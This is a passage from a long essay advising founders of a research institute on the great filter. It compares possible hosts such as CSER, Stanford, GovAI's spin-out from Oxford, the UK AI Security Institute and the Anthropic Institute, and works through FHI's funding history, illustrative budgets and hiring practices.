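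### A body that crosses faculties: CSER

CSER is also part of its university, but it does not depend on a single discipline. In 2023 the university launched the Institute for Technology and Humanity, which now houses CSER, the Leverhulme Centre and the Centre for Human-inspired AI. According to CSER, the institute exists to combine the humanities and social sciences with the natural, medical and technical sciences.

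Such a host suits a subject that no department regards as its own. CSER works on much more than AI, and a single faculty would have struggled to place some of its staff. CSER's early growth also suggests that a university can hire quickly enough when it has the money, since the first researchers arrived late mainly because the centre was waiting for a large grant.

The comparison with FHI is imperfect. FHI also grew fast for a time, to about 40 staff, before its faculty intervened, and CSER has never been that large. A cross-faculty body also does not protect an institute from the university itself, which still signs the contracts. An institute on the filter faces another risk, because two of the three centres at Cambridge's new institute are about AI. A small group studying the origin of life might find that shared events, posts and fundraising moved towards AI. Founders would do better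 to look for a cross-faculty body that already includes planetary scientists.

### A programme inside an established centre: Stanford

The Stanford Existential Risks Initiative grew out of a course on preventing human extinction. Stephen Luby, a professor of medicine who works on infectious diseases, and Paul Edwards, a senior research scholar at CISAC, taught the course together. Both already had jobs at Stanford and CISAC hosted the initiative, so nobody had to create a legal body or recruit a director.

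CISAC also had contacts that a new organisation would have needed years to build. When Founders Pledge recommended the initiative to donors in about 2021, it noted that CISAC's last co-director had become a senior official at the Pentagon, and that the former secretary of state Condoleezza Rice had begun her career with a CISAC fellowship. The initiative held a conference in April 2021, less than a year after its launch. Participants included the AI researcher Stuart Russell and Rose Gottemoeller, who had negotiated a nuclear arms treaty with Russia for the United States.

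The model was also cheap. CISAC wanted about $100,000 a year for a postdoctoral fellow, who would do research and teach one or two undergraduate courses. Another $100,000 a year would have covered part of Edwards's salary. The arrangement's weakness was that Edwards, one of the initiative's two directors, had no tenured post and depended on grants and gifts, even though the initiative had Stanford's name.

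The host centre's interests also limit a programme of this kind. CISAC works on international security, so nuclear war, pandemics and AI fit easily, but the great filter does not, and the initiative's 2026 symposium included no obvious place for it. An astronomy department or a centre for astrobiology would be a more natural home. Two professors there could teach a course on the filter, hire one postdoctoral researcher and find out within a couple of years whether students and donors were interested. If they were not, the professors would still have their jobs and little money would have been lost.

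### Charities that employ people, and charities that help universities do so

An independent charity employs its own staff, opens its own bank account and answers to its own board. The Global Catastrophic Risk Institute has worked this way since 2011. This model gives an institute more control over what it studies than any other model does. MIRI did not need a faculty to agree when it turned from research towards policy in 2024, and it could hire people who had no academic qualifications.

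In exchange, the charity has to do everything that a university does for its departments. It must run a payroll, keep accounts, buy insurance and obtain visas for foreign staff. It cannot award doctorates, and journalists and officials may never have heard of it. If donations stop, there is no larger body to pay salaries for a few months. If the founder has three employees, one of them may spend most of the week on administration.

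A university can host a research group while BERI receives donations and spends them on the group's behalf. In 2020, Open Philanthropy recommended $450,000 for GovAI, which was then still part of FHI, and sent the money through BERI, according to Longterm Wiki's *Centre for the Governance of AI*. GovAI planned to use it to support visits by two senior researchers and a postdoctoral researcher.

A service charity can pay visitors, assistants or programmers without waiting for a faculty to create posts for them. The university still provides the group's name, students and permanent staff. BERI helped with the first MATS programmes at Stanford in a similar way.

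Such help cannot override a university's decisions, though. BERI could receive money for people at FHI, but it could not renew an Oxford contract or lift a hiring freeze. A group that relies on BERI must also deal with two administrations, which may disagree about who is responsible for a visitor or a piece of equipment. The arrangement works best when the university supports the group but is slow to act.

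### Changing hosts: how GovAI left Oxford

A spin-out is a team that leaves its host to become an independent organisation. GovAI is the best example in this field because its own announcements and policies cover each stage of the move.

In 2021 GovAI's director, Allan Dafoe, had the chance to take a senior job at DeepMind, an AI company owned by Google's parent company, Alphabet. The university told him he could not hold both posts. According to GovAI, its status as an Oxford research centre depended on his holding both, and it chose to become an independent charity. It had already considered this, because a charity would have much less administration and could take on new kinds of work. Most of its members were also based at other universities, companies and think tanks, so an Oxford affiliation mattered less to them.

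Sandberg says more bluntly that the team left to escape restrictions imposed by the philosophy faculty's administration. The two accounts are compatible, because Dafoe's job offer decided the timing and the administrative burden had already made leaving attractive. They may differ in tone because GovAI made its announcement while several FHI researchers still needed the university's approval to take part in the new organisation, whereas Sandberg wrote after FHI had closed.

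GovAI became independent in stages. At first it had no legal body of its own, so it relied on fiscal sponsorship, in which an existing charity receives a project's money and takes legal responsibility for it. The Centre for Effective Altruism was its temporary sponsor, according to GovAI's relaunch announcement. GovAI's acting director, Ben Garfinkel, was still a research fellow at FHI, and the two organisations shared a building.

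Effective Ventures, a charity that controlled several projects, later became GovAI's sponsor, and its trustees had authority over GovAI. GovAI had an advisory board and promised to follow its recommendations, although they were not binding. GovAI had left one host and temporarily had another, but the new host let it run its own affairs.

GovAI's last step was to create its own legal bodies. Companies House's *Company Overview for CENTRE FOR THE GOVERNANCE OF AI (15883729)* dates the British one to 7 August 2024. It is a company limited by guarantee, which has no shareholders and is a common form for British non-profits. GovAI is now an American charity with this company as its subsidiary. The whole process took about three years.

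Grants to GovAI from the Survival and Flourishing Fund followed the same path. In 2023, Effective Ventures received $116,000 for GovAI, according to Longterm Wiki's *General Support of Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI)*. In 2025, GovAI's own American corporation received $756,000, of which $696,000 was matching funding, according to Longterm Wiki's *Grant to Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI)*.

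GovAI gained the freedom to choose its staff and activities. It kept its research and fellowships, and soon planned a conference, student prizes and more advice to policymakers. It also outlasted FHI, which closed four months before the British company was formed. GovAI describes 2025 as its most productive year of research so far, and reports a growing number of requests for advice from institutions, including AI companies. Its independence probably helped, but public interest in AI governance grew so much in these years that GovAI might have done well under any host that let it hire.

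GovAI's losses from leaving Oxford are harder to measure. It lost its status as an Oxford research centre and the university's administrative services, and it had to build a board and raise money for its own running costs. By then it had built a reputation and a network of researchers at Oxford, which a new institute that began as a charity would lack. GovAI's history is therefore better evidence for starting inside a university and leaving later than for avoiding universities.

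The move also exposed a conflict of interest. Dafoe was to co-lead GovAI while working for DeepMind, and GovAI's research agenda included the question of when governments should take control of AI companies. A reader of the announcement on the EA Forum asked how a DeepMind employee could help lead such work. GovAI replied that people would withdraw from decisions where they had a clear conflict, and that it wanted a board with no majority from industry, policy or academia.

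GovAI's later policy was stricter. It required staff and affiliates to withdraw from decisions if they had a moderate or strong conflict of interest, and those with a strong conflict could not offer an opinion either. GovAI also refused donations from for-profit organisations. Dafoe chaired the advisory board at that stage, but he is not among the four directors GovAI now lists. GovAI describes its present board as drawn from academia, philanthropy and policy, whereas the earlier advisory board included people from industry. Oxford had refused to let Dafoe hold two posts, so GovAI did not need its own rule to keep the jobs separate. After leaving the university, it had to write and enforce its own rules.

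### Government as host

The UK AI Security Institute is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, and its staff are government employees paid with public money. It began in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, and the government renamed it in February 2025 to reflect a greater emphasis on national security and crime.

Unlike a charity, a government institute works alongside ministers and officials, so it can give them its findings quickly and in confidence. It can also handle secret information. AI companies have given the British institute access to some models before release, although no law required them to.

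The same closeness to government limits what the institute can study. The change of name shows how directly ministers can alter such an institute's priorities. No Act of Parliament established it, so a future government could merge or close it without passing a law. Staff can give frank advice in private, but they cannot easily criticise government policy in public. Research with no effect on policy for decades would be likely to lose its funding in a spending review.

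For these reasons a government is an unlikely host for an institute on the great filter, but it could be a useful partner. Sandberg recalls that several of FHI's junior researchers took temporary government posts to advise on technology policy. An institute that lends out staff this way gets some of the access and keeps control of its own agenda. For work on the filter, a space agency would be at least as useful a partner, because it decides which missions look for life and which planets its telescopes observe.

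### The Anthropic Institute

On 11 March 2026 Anthropic announced an institute to study how powerful AI will affect society. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic launches an institute to tackle AI risks* (2026) describes it as a business unit of the company, so it is not a separate charity. Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark leads it under the new title of Head of Public Benefit.

The institute combined three existing teams. The Frontier Red Team tests the limits of what AI systems can do, including in cybersecurity. The other two study how people use AI and how it affects jobs and the economy. Anthropic also named three recruits. Matt Botvinick, formerly of Google DeepMind, would lead work on AI and the rule of law. The others were the economist Anton Korinek, on leave from the University of Virginia, and Zoë Hitzig, who had studied AI's social and economic effects at OpenAI.

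No charity or university institute in this field has started on the scale of Anthropic's. Field reported in *Anthropic is launching a new think tank amid Pentagon blacklist fight* that the institute had about 30 people at launch and that Clark expected the number to double every year. At that rate it would have around 240 after three years, whereas FHI took more than a decade to reach 40.

#### The case for working inside the company

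Anthropic's main argument is that the companies building the most advanced AI can see evidence that no one else can. It has records of how people use its models, can test them before release, and knows how far AI is speeding up its own research. In its research agenda for the institute, Anthropic (2026) recalls its earlier claim that effective safety research requires close contact with the most advanced systems, and applies the same reasoning to research on security, the economy and society.

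For some questions this is hard to dispute. The agenda promises more detailed information about how AI tools have accelerated work at Anthropic, which outsiders could otherwise only guess from public statements. It also covers how to rehearse for an intelligence explosion and what would make it possible to slow one down, and a researcher who can watch the early stages from inside has an obvious advantage in studying both.

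Working inside a company might also give researchers more influence. Anthropic says the institute's findings will affect what the company publishes and how it releases its technology. They should also inform its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which is supposed to keep the company acting for humanity's long-term benefit. The trust and staff from across the company helped develop the research agenda. An outside institute might make the same recommendations and never learn whether anyone at the company had read them.

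#### The conflict of interest

Anthropic has a financial interest in what the institute finds. Field asked Clark what would happen if the research made the company look bad. Clark answered that the co-founders had similar values about disclosure, and that he and the chief executive, Dario Amodei, had agreed a few days earlier on the importance of transparency. He also noted that Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, a company whose directors may pursue aims other than profit.

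These are reasons to expect openness from the present leaders, but those leaders can change their minds or leave. None of these reasons gives a researcher the right to publish an unwelcome result, and permission to consider other aims does not oblige leaders to put them first.

Clark told Field that Anthropic regards its spending on safety as "a profit center", because research helps businesses to trust the company. This gives Anthropic a reason to keep paying for the institute even when money is short, but also a reason to prefer research that reassures customers. The institute has no fixed share of computing power. Anthropic reserves some for training its most advanced models and divides the rest week by week according to what seems most important, though Clark did not expect conflicts.

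Anthropic launched the institute days after suing the US government for designating it a supply-chain risk, which followed a dispute over military uses of its models. The company said that at least hundreds of millions of dollars of revenue were in danger. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* that it has since filed to go public. Public shareholders would have their own reasons to care about what the institute publishes. Mowshowitz, a frequent commentator on AI, considers Anthropic's safety culture relatively strong but still inadequate.

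A company can mislead readers by choosing which accurate studies to publish. Suppose its researchers complete ten sound studies, five reassuring and five worrying. If it publishes all the reassuring ones and only two of the others, readers will see five reassuring results out of seven and get too favourable an impression. Outsiders who do not know about the unpublished studies cannot count them. This example is invented and is not meant to describe Anthropic's practice.

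GovAI staff who have a conflict of interest can withdraw from a decision and leave it to colleagues who have none. That would not work at the Anthropic Institute, where everyone works for the company whose products and policies they study. One item on its agenda is whether governments or companies should have the power to slow an intelligence explosion, and however honest the researchers are, their employer has a stake in the answer.

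#### Access without employment

Anthropic has tested a way for outsiders to use some of its evidence. Its *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) acknowledges that AI companies' published analyses often address the companies' own questions. Outsiders can use public datasets to study their own questions, but these datasets contain too much casual use to be representative. Anthropic therefore ran a pilot project in which three outside research groups designed studies of how people use Claude. Anthropic collected the data with a tool that protects users' privacy, and the groups analyzed it themselves.

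This deals with part of the objection. The outside groups chose what to ask and drew their own conclusions, so the company could not leave out awkward questions. However, it still controlled the data and the tool, and it can decide whether to continue the pilot. Three groups are also a very small share of the researchers who might want access. Even so, the pilot weakens the claim that people must work for an AI company to study what happens inside it. If more companies offered such access, and an independent body chose the projects, there would be less reason to accept the conflict of interest.

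An institute on the great filter would gain little from a company host. The agenda of the Anthropic Institute covers the economy, threats and resilience, how AI systems behave in use, and AI research itself, but not other civilisations or the origin of life. The evidence on those subjects comes from fossils, laboratories and telescopes, and most of it is available to anyone who can read the papers. A founder offered money by an AI company should at least ask for a written right to publish, a budget fixed for several years and a public list of studies started.

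### Dividing the host's powers

An institute can draw on more than one host, which is useful because no single host combines a university's standing with a charity's freedom. GovAI expected most of its collaborators to have employers elsewhere. An institute on the filter could do the same, with a small charity employing the director and a few full-time researchers while astronomers, geologists and biologists kept their university posts and gave part of their time. These scientists would bring students, laboratories and credibility. The arrangement would also prevent any one faculty from closing the whole institute.

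Under this plan, the university members would have other duties, and a department might object if they neglected those duties. A charity also needs enough money to pay its core staff from the start. A founder who has a willing professor but no large donor could more realistically start with a programme inside an existing centre, then spin it out if the work grows.

Founders who choose a university should settle the terms for leaving before they sign. The agreement should state who approves appointments, how quickly the host must process them, and how much notice it must give before closing the institute. It should also state whether the team keeps unspent grants, the website and the institute's name if it leaves. The Future of Humanity Institute lost the ability to update its own website in 2022, two years before it closed.

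## Raising and budgeting the money

FHI started with money from James Martin and grew to its largest size with money from Open Philanthropy. In between, it also did research for the European Union and an insurance company. Sandberg lists most of the sums, which show how FHI's funding sources changed and how those sources affected its work.

### FHI's income

The Oxford school that Martin had endowed gave FHI £1.3 million between 2006 and 2012. In 2011 FHI secured another £1.2 million from the school, covering 2012 to 2014, for a programme on long-range technological change. The insurer Amlin paid £0.9 million for a joint project between 2013 and 2016, and private donors gave £760,000 before 2016.

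Sandberg's percentages for 2005–2016 cover only these three sources. They exclude the EU's money for ENHANCE, the project on human enhancement, for which he gives no figure. They also exclude two 2015 awards: $1.8 million from the Future of Life Institute to FHI researchers and €2 million from the European Research Council to Bostrom. The table adds the 2015 awards and Open Philanthropy's two main grants, converting foreign currency at roughly 2015 rates ($1.55 and €1.40 to the pound).

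| Source | Awards | Share of 2005–2016 funding, by Sandberg's count | Share of all awards in this table (rounded) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Martin School | £2.5 million (2006–2014) | 60% | 11% |
| Amlin | £0.9 million (2013–2016) | 20% | 4% |
| Private donors | £0.76 million (before 2016) | 20% | 3% |
| Future of Life Institute | About £1.2 million (2015) | Not counted | 5% |
| European Research Council | About £1.4 million (2015) | Not counted | 7% |
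| Open Philanthropy | £1.6 million (2017) and up to £13.4 million (2018) | None | 69% |

The first three sources together provided about £4.2 million, or roughly £400,000 a year. By early 2017 FHI was spending about £1 million a year, according to Open Philanthropy's *Future of Humanity Institute* (2017). Most of its income at the time came from academic grants, which arrive irregularly and are hard to predict.

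The 2018 award could have provided about £4.5 million a year for three years, more than four times what FHI had been spending. Open Philanthropy committed $12.3 million (about £9.4 million at $1.30 to the pound) and made the rest conditional on successful hiring. Counting only the committed part would lower Open Philanthropy's share in the table from 69 to about 62 per cent. FHI never spent much of the award, because its faculty froze hiring in 2020.

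Open Philanthropy also made smaller grants that the table leaves out. In May 2020 it recommended £1.3 million for the Research Scholars Programme, which gave junior researchers two years at FHI. Another grant, of $939,263, was for doctoral positions. According to Longterm Wiki, it gave $400,000 for FHI's administration in November 2021. That money went through Effective Ventures, the charity that later sponsored GovAI, rather than Oxford. A funder can sometimes avoid a slow host's delays this way, but only for work the host does not have to do itself.

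### Projects chosen by the funder

FHI's part of ENHANCE was to study cognitive enhancement, the improvement of mental abilities such as memory. This fit FHI's original mission fairly well. But FHI had only three salaried researchers besides Bostrom, and the project's required reports left them less time for other questions. Sandberg recalls that in these years staff felt strong pressure to write papers that conventional academics would recognise, and sometimes took on less relevant topics to pay the bills.

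Between November 2005 and July 2007, FHI produced 40 journal papers, 43 other articles and book chapters, and five books. But the range of subjects made some people worry that the institute lacked focus. Sandberg quotes a LessWrong comment that explained the problem from FHI's side. Without enough private money, FHI had to chase academic grants, which forced it to do less relevant work. Private donors might then see that work as a reason not to give, even though their money would have made it unnecessary.

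The Amlin project was further from FHI's interests. It looked at insurers' reliance on the same catastrophe models. If a model has a serious error, all of its users may underestimate the same danger and run short of money at the same time. Amlin and FHI studied this risk along with the biases of the people who use the models, and in 2015 they produced a system for scoring the risk. As far as Sandberg knows, the project was the first industry collaboration in the history of Oxford's philosophy department.

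A photograph from January 2014 shows a project team of seven, which was large for an institute of FHI's size. The project brought in about £300,000 a year from Amlin, more than the Martin School had given in a typical early year. Sandberg considers the research useful but not a natural fit for FHI. It is hard to say what FHI would have done with the time instead, but without Amlin's money it might have employed fewer people and done no more work on existential risk.

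An institute on the great filter could look for funders whose questions are closer to its own. Insurers, for example, want to know how often very large volcanic eruptions happen, and researchers on the filter need the same estimate to judge how many planets natural disasters sterilise. A founder considering an offer of this kind of funding could ask whether the institute would want the results if nobody were paying for them.

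### What unrestricted money made possible

An institute may spend unrestricted funding on any work within its mission. FHI used £1 million of Open Philanthropy's 2017 grant to raise its unrestricted reserves from £327,000 to £1.327 million, increasing them from about four months of spending to about sixteen.

The larger reserve was meant to cover delays and gaps in academic grants. An institute may lose a good candidate to another job while it waits to hear about a grant, or it may have a researcher whose grant ends in June when the next begins in October. With enough in reserve, FHI could make firm offers and keep people on between grants. Open Philanthropy thought £327,000 would have allowed much less of this.

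The money also changed what FHI studied. Staff could set up their own groups with wide autonomy, and FHI added teams on biosafety and population ethics, as well as schemes for junior researchers and doctoral students. Sandberg calls this funding "generous and unrestricted". The 2018 award did name its main purposes, including the training programme, biosecurity and AI governance, but such restrictions do little harm when, as here, the institute already wants to pursue those subjects.

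Open Philanthropy had doubts about how much good more money for FHI would do. Much of FHI's most influential work was Bostrom's own, and his position was already funded. He also gave junior researchers relatively little guidance, so doubling the budget might produce far less than twice as much valuable research. Any institute built around one exceptional person faces this risk.

Looking back, Sandberg concludes that long-term funding with fewer restrictions on topic is more valuable than "big funding". FHI's figures support this. The £1 million for reserves was immediately useful, but the much larger 2018 award depended on hiring faster than the faculty could sustain.

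### Cambridge and the funders behind the funders

By June 2022, CSER had received more than $200,000 from the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF), in addition to Jaan Tallinn's seed money, other early gifts and the Templeton World Charity Foundation's grant, according to the EA Forum's *Centre for the Study of Existential Risk*. Belonging to an ancient university has not made CSER financially secure. *Support us*, an appeal on its website, says that none of its work would be possible without donors.

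The Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence had a more secure start, with a ten-year grant that averaged £1 million a year across four universities. Open Philanthropy's 2018 award to FHI could have been worth more than four times as much each year, but was planned to last only three years. With ten years of funding, a director can offer longer contracts and begin projects that may take five years to produce anything. The Leverhulme arrangement would probably be more useful for an institute on the great filter, which might spend years waiting for a telescope or a Mars mission.

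Tallinn now gives much of his money through SFF, which asks a group of recommenders to assess applications. Mowshowitz, who has served three times, writes in *The Big Nonprofits Post 2025* that he struggled to find worthy applications in 2021. By 2025 there were more high-quality ones than in any earlier round he had judged, and many of the organisations were outgrowing SFF's ability to support them. He worked well over the required hours and still could not investigate every promising application seriously, so he relied on rules of thumb. A proposal about the great filter would be at a disadvantage because recommenders would first have to learn why the subject matters.

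Founders should find out where a funder's money comes from before counting it as a separate source, because an institute with grants from four organisations may depend on only two fortunes. About a decade ago the Future of Life Institute, itself a funder, received $1 million from Cari Tuna and her husband, the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, according to Forbes India's *Change agents*. Their foundation, Good Ventures, was also the main source of Open Philanthropy's money. Tallinn has supported FHI, CSER and MIRI as well as SFF.

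### The collapse of the Future Fund

In November 2022 FTX, the cryptocurrency exchange behind the Future Fund, went bankrupt. The fund's staff resigned and warned that the fund would probably be unable to pay many of the grants it had promised. Some organisations had already hired people or planned projects relying on those promises, and had to look for other donors at short notice.

Even grantees who had already received their money could lose it, because the people managing a bankruptcy can try to recover past payments for the company's creditors. Effective Ventures later agreed to return about $27 million. A grantee that had spent such a gift on salaries would have had to repay it from other income.

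A court sentenced FTX's founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, to 25 years in prison for fraud. Cameron Meyer Shorb, who runs an animal welfare charity, says effective altruists have learned not to rely too heavily on any one funder (*Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*, Associated Press, via WFTV). They have only partly applied this lesson, since a few sources still provide most of the money for work on existential risk.

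### What funders pay for in late 2026

On 18 November 2025 Open Philanthropy changed its name to Coefficient Giving to reflect its plan to work with more donors. Its programme areas became funds that other people can contribute to, and it also advises donors who want to give more than $250,000 a year (Coefficient Giving, 2025). Good Ventures remains its largest partner, but other donors supplied more than $200 million of the money Coefficient Giving directed in 2025, roughly double the previous year's amount.

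Coefficient Giving directed over $1 billion across all its causes in 2025, according to its *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026). Its grants for technical AI safety rose from $46 million to $157 million in a year, spread over more than 200 grants. It now wants to help create organisations that could absorb much more money in 2027 and 2028. The chief executive, Alexander Berger, writes that many of its best grants became possible only after its staff recruited a founder. Recruiting founders takes a lot of staff time per dollar granted, so a founder with a plan and a willing host would save the funder some of that work.

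Most of this interest is in AI. Coefficient Giving's *Project Tailwind* is a call for founders to solve neglected AI safety problems. The great filter may be just as neglected, but it does not fit that call. A smaller possibility is Coefficient Giving's rolling funding for programmes and events on global catastrophic risk. CSDE, a research centre at the University of Washington, advertised this funding in a February notice, *Coefficient Giving* (2026). A workshop on the filter might qualify if it dealt with future dangers as well as the origin of life.

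Other funders are smaller or more specialised:

- Longview Philanthropy directed over $50 million in 2025 and supported more than 50 projects on catastrophic and existential risks, as Longview's *Join 2000 people donating through the ECF* reports.
- Founders Pledge received $10.8 million for its programme on global catastrophic risks in 2025 and supported 15 grantees. It has become one of the largest funders of unofficial diplomacy on these risks.
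- The Alignment Project, which the UK AI Security Institute created, has more than £27 million for independent research. Business Today's *OpenAI commits $7.5 million to independent AI alignment research fund* puts its typical grants at £50,000 to £1 million and lists economics, game theory and cognitive science among the fields it covers.

Much larger sums may follow. Olson (2026) reports in *How AI giants will reshape global philanthropy* that in October 2026 Anthropic announced a public benefit fund that would hold 5 per cent of its shares. The company then went public at a valuation of $1.5 trillion, which would make that stake worth about $75 billion. Its seven co-founders have also promised to give away 80 per cent of their shares, worth $112 billion at the same valuation.

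Founders should not build a budget on this money yet. Many Anthropic employees cannot sell or donate most of their shares until spring 2027. The public benefit fund may also do little for research on existential risk, because Anthropic says much of its AI safety work will stay inside the company and has suggested the labour market as one use for the fund. Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, reports Berger's projection that AI wealth could add about $40 billion a year to American philanthropy. The projection assumed both Anthropic and OpenAI would go public, and Berger presented it as a model's output, not a promise.

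Stan also points out that outside scrutiny of AI companies increasingly depends on those companies' share prices. Tuna and Moskovitz moved their own Anthropic stake into a non-profit vehicle early in 2025 to direct any large return to philanthropy and avoid appearing to have a conflict of interest. They no longer stand to profit personally from the stake, but a sharp fall in AI shares would still leave less to give away. An institute that took all its money from AI fortunes could lose several donors in the same month.

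### A three-year budget

Suppose a founder wants to employ a director, four researchers and an administrator in Britain for three years. The following figures are illustrative assumptions, which the founder should replace with the host's pay scales and charges.

| Item | Assumption |
|---|---|
| Director's salary | £90,000 a year |
| Salary of each researcher | £50,000 a year |
| Administrator's salary | £35,000 a year |
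| Employer's tax and pension contributions | 28% of salary |
| Travel, visitors, workshops and computing | £16,000 a year for each researcher |
| Rent, accounts, insurance and legal advice, if the institute is a charity | £70,000 a year |
| University overheads | 10%, 25% or 60% of direct costs |
| Pay rises and inflation | None |

The 28 per cent comes from published rates. A British employer pays National Insurance, a payroll tax, at 15 per cent of salary above £5,000, and universities pay 14.5 per cent of salary into the main academic pension scheme. On a salary of £50,000 these come to £6,750 and £7,250, or £14,000 in total.

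Salaries total £325,000 a year, or £416,000 with the employer's contributions. Travel and other research costs add £64,000, which brings the direct cost to £480,000 a year, or £1.44 million over three years.

Overheads are what a university adds to a grant to pay for shared services such as buildings, libraries and payroll. The middle rate, 25 per cent, is the flat rate the European Research Council pays on most direct costs. Some large American universities charge around 60 per cent on federal grants. The 10 per cent case represents a donor who agrees to pay only a small amount towards overheads.

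| Cost over three years | Independent charity | University at 10% | University at 25% | University at 60% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Staff | £1,248,000 | £1,248,000 | £1,248,000 | £1,248,000 |
| Research costs | £192,000 | £192,000 | £192,000 | £192,000 |
| Overheads or charity's running costs | £210,000 | £144,000 | £360,000 | £864,000 |
| Total | £1,650,000 | £1,584,000 | £1,800,000 | £2,304,000 |

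If a donor offers exactly £1.65 million, the charity can employ all four researchers. Each researcher's direct cost is £240,000 over three years, so with the same money a university charging 25 per cent could afford only three, and one charging 60 per cent only two.

On these assumptions, the university is cheaper than the charity if its rate is below about 15 per cent. But a charity may need a second administrator for work that a university would do centrally. At the same salary, this would cost another £44,800 a year and raise the break-even rate to about 24 per cent, so the two models would cost nearly the same at the European rate.

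A low overhead rate may not cover the administrative work of employing people, in which case the department has to find the money elsewhere or delay the work. A larger contribution to the faculty's costs might have helped FHI use the 2018 award. A founder who agrees to pay more should ask for something specific in return, such as a named member of staff to process appointments.

### The cost of hiring a year late

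Suppose the institute is at the university that charges 25 per cent. The director and administrator start on time, but all four researchers and the research costs start a year late.

| Outcome | Planned | One year late, grant ends on time | One year late, grant extended by a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spending | £1.8 million | £1.4 million | £2.0 million |
| Years of research work | 12 | 8 | 12 |
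| Cost for each year of research work | £150,000 | £175,000 | About £167,000 |

In the first year the institute spends £200,000 instead of £600,000. If the grant ends on the original date, £400,000 is left over and a third of the planned research never happens. If the funder allows an extra year, the researchers can do all the work, but the institute needs £200,000 on top of the original grant to pay the director and administrator for a fourth year.

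The institute could instead hire six researchers for the last two years. This would use up the £1.8 million and provide the planned twelve years of research. But it would have to find six good people at once and offer them shorter contracts, which would make the jobs less attractive.

The founder can reduce the damage by agreeing with the funder that the three years will begin when the first researcher arrives, with a smaller payment beforehand for the director and recruitment. Tallinn's support for CSER worked somewhat like this, since it paid for part of a manager's time before the research team existed.

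### Combining several funders

A grant restricted to AI might pay for one of the four researchers, if that person works on how AI could affect interstellar expansion. At the 25 per cent rate this would cover £300,000, a sixth of the total. The other £1.5 million would have to come from donors who care about the filter or about existential risk in general, or from foundations that support basic science. Project grants often exclude a director's ordinary duties, so the institute should seek unrestricted money for the director and administrator first. These two posts cost £600,000 over three years, including overheads.

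A reserve would give the institute time if it lost a funder. Suppose it keeps six months of spending, £300,000, in addition to the three-year budget. If one donor provides 70 per cent of its income, roughly Open Philanthropy's share of FHI's listed awards, losing that donor leaves a gap of £420,000 a year, and the reserve lasts less than nine months. If the largest donor provides 40 per cent, the gap is £240,000 a year and the reserve lasts fifteen months. Both figures assume that the institute makes no cuts and that its other donors continue to pay. Those donors are less likely to continue if all the donors' wealth depends on the same companies.

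Replacing a major grant may take more than nine months. CSER bid for European money in January 2013 and was still waiting for the result that summer. A director with three years of funding should therefore start applying for the next grant by the middle of the second year, even if the last researcher has only just arrived.

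## Hiring researchers, organising their work and judging the results

FHI could not recruit from an established discipline, because the one it needed did not yet exist. Bostrom told Ough that in his first appointments he wanted "brainpower especially", and a willingness to work on questions that had no settled method. Sandberg, one of the earliest recruits, explained some neuroscience to members of the philosophy faculty at his interview and mentioned that he could design websites. In January 2006 he joined a team that soon consisted of three salaried researchers and a director. Just before the COVID-19 pandemic, FHI had about 40 staff, as well as interns, summer fellows and visiting academics.

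### How FHI worked

Researchers at FHI did not have to teach, and over time they felt less pressure to publish in conventional ways. Bostrom compared them to jewels, each of which needed its own setting. They seldom met to plan or organise. Most meetings were for presenting research or discussing ideas, often informally. When FHI moved to larger rooms in the early 2010s, Sandberg insisted on more whiteboards, which came to line the central room.

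FHI's contracts usually lasted two or three years. According to Sandberg, Oxford made it almost impossible to dismiss anyone, so FHI could risk hiring an unusual candidate only if the job had an end date. He estimates that FHI offered extensions to perhaps 30 per cent of the people it hired.

This policy means the institute will always be recruiting. The table shows the effect on a team of ten, assuming that each extension is as long as the first contract, that nobody turns down an extension and that nobody leaves early.

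| Length of contract | Share extended each time | Average stay | New researchers needed each year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 30% | 2.9 years | 3.5 |
| 3 years | 30% | 4.3 years | 2.3 |
| 5 years | 30% | 7.1 years | 1.4 |
| 3 years | 70% | 10 years | 1 |

With contracts like FHI's, the team would have to replace two to four people every year, which it can do only while the host allows new appointments. After the faculty froze hiring in 2020, FHI shrank almost every time a contract ended.

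FHI had plenty of applicants, but it often found them too narrowly focused and uninterested in linking their research to other people's. In 2018 it began training its own researchers. The two-year Research Scholars Programme, led by the mathematician Owen Cotton-Barratt, let young researchers learn from the staff and contribute to their work, and the doctoral scholarships did something similar for students. Through both schemes, FHI could see how people worked before considering them for a research post.

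Sandberg recalls that the most successful administrators also took part in the research, joining discussions and helping to write papers. He advises founders to choose curious people for these jobs, because administrators need to understand what the institute is for as its work becomes more complicated.

### The costs of working this way

Sandberg believes that short contracts selected people who loved the work and put off careerists. Such contracts would also have put off people with children or a mortgage, and almost anyone with a permanent post elsewhere. An institute on the great filter would suffer more from this than FHI did, since it needs geologists and astronomers with years of experience. FHI could not offer much extra pay to make up for the risk, because its salaries had to fit Oxford's scales. A researcher on a two-year contract may also have to start applying for other jobs after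 a year, and has a reason not to criticise the director who will decide whether to extend the contract.

A founder could keep the trial period and reduce these drawbacks. For example, the institute could offer researchers a two-year contract and tell them at least nine months before it ends whether they will get another five years. Experienced scientists could keep their university posts and join part-time.

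FHI wanted to ignore credentials, but the faculty insisted on conventional academic careers. Sandberg says this put minorities at a disadvantage and sometimes practically prevented FHI from hiring people from under-represented groups. University rules also made it hard to bring in other skills. Jan Kulveit, who led FHI's COVID-19 forecasting, wanted to extend the forecasts to the whole world, and a donor offered to pay. FHI did not go ahead, partly because the money would have paid for outside software engineers and the university could not easily accept it on those terms.

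The faculty's side has some merit. A panel that includes outsiders makes it harder for a director to hire friends or people who share his opinions, and the "interesting perspectives" that FHI valued are hard for anyone else to check. A work test might satisfy both sides. Applicants could spend two days estimating how hard one step of the filter was, and assessors from different disciplines could mark the answers without knowing who wrote them.

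The lack of planning became a bigger problem as FHI grew. Four people can keep up with one another's work over lunch because they form only six pairs, while forty people form 780. Sandberg writes that an institute of that size needs a more formal structure, and that FHI "somewhat failed" to create one without causing new problems. Bostrom guarded his time for research. Tanya Singh, who held several senior administrative posts at FHI over five years, told Ough that she had knocked on his door only seven or eight times. When Cotton-Barratt resigned in 2021, he criticised Bostrom's delegation.

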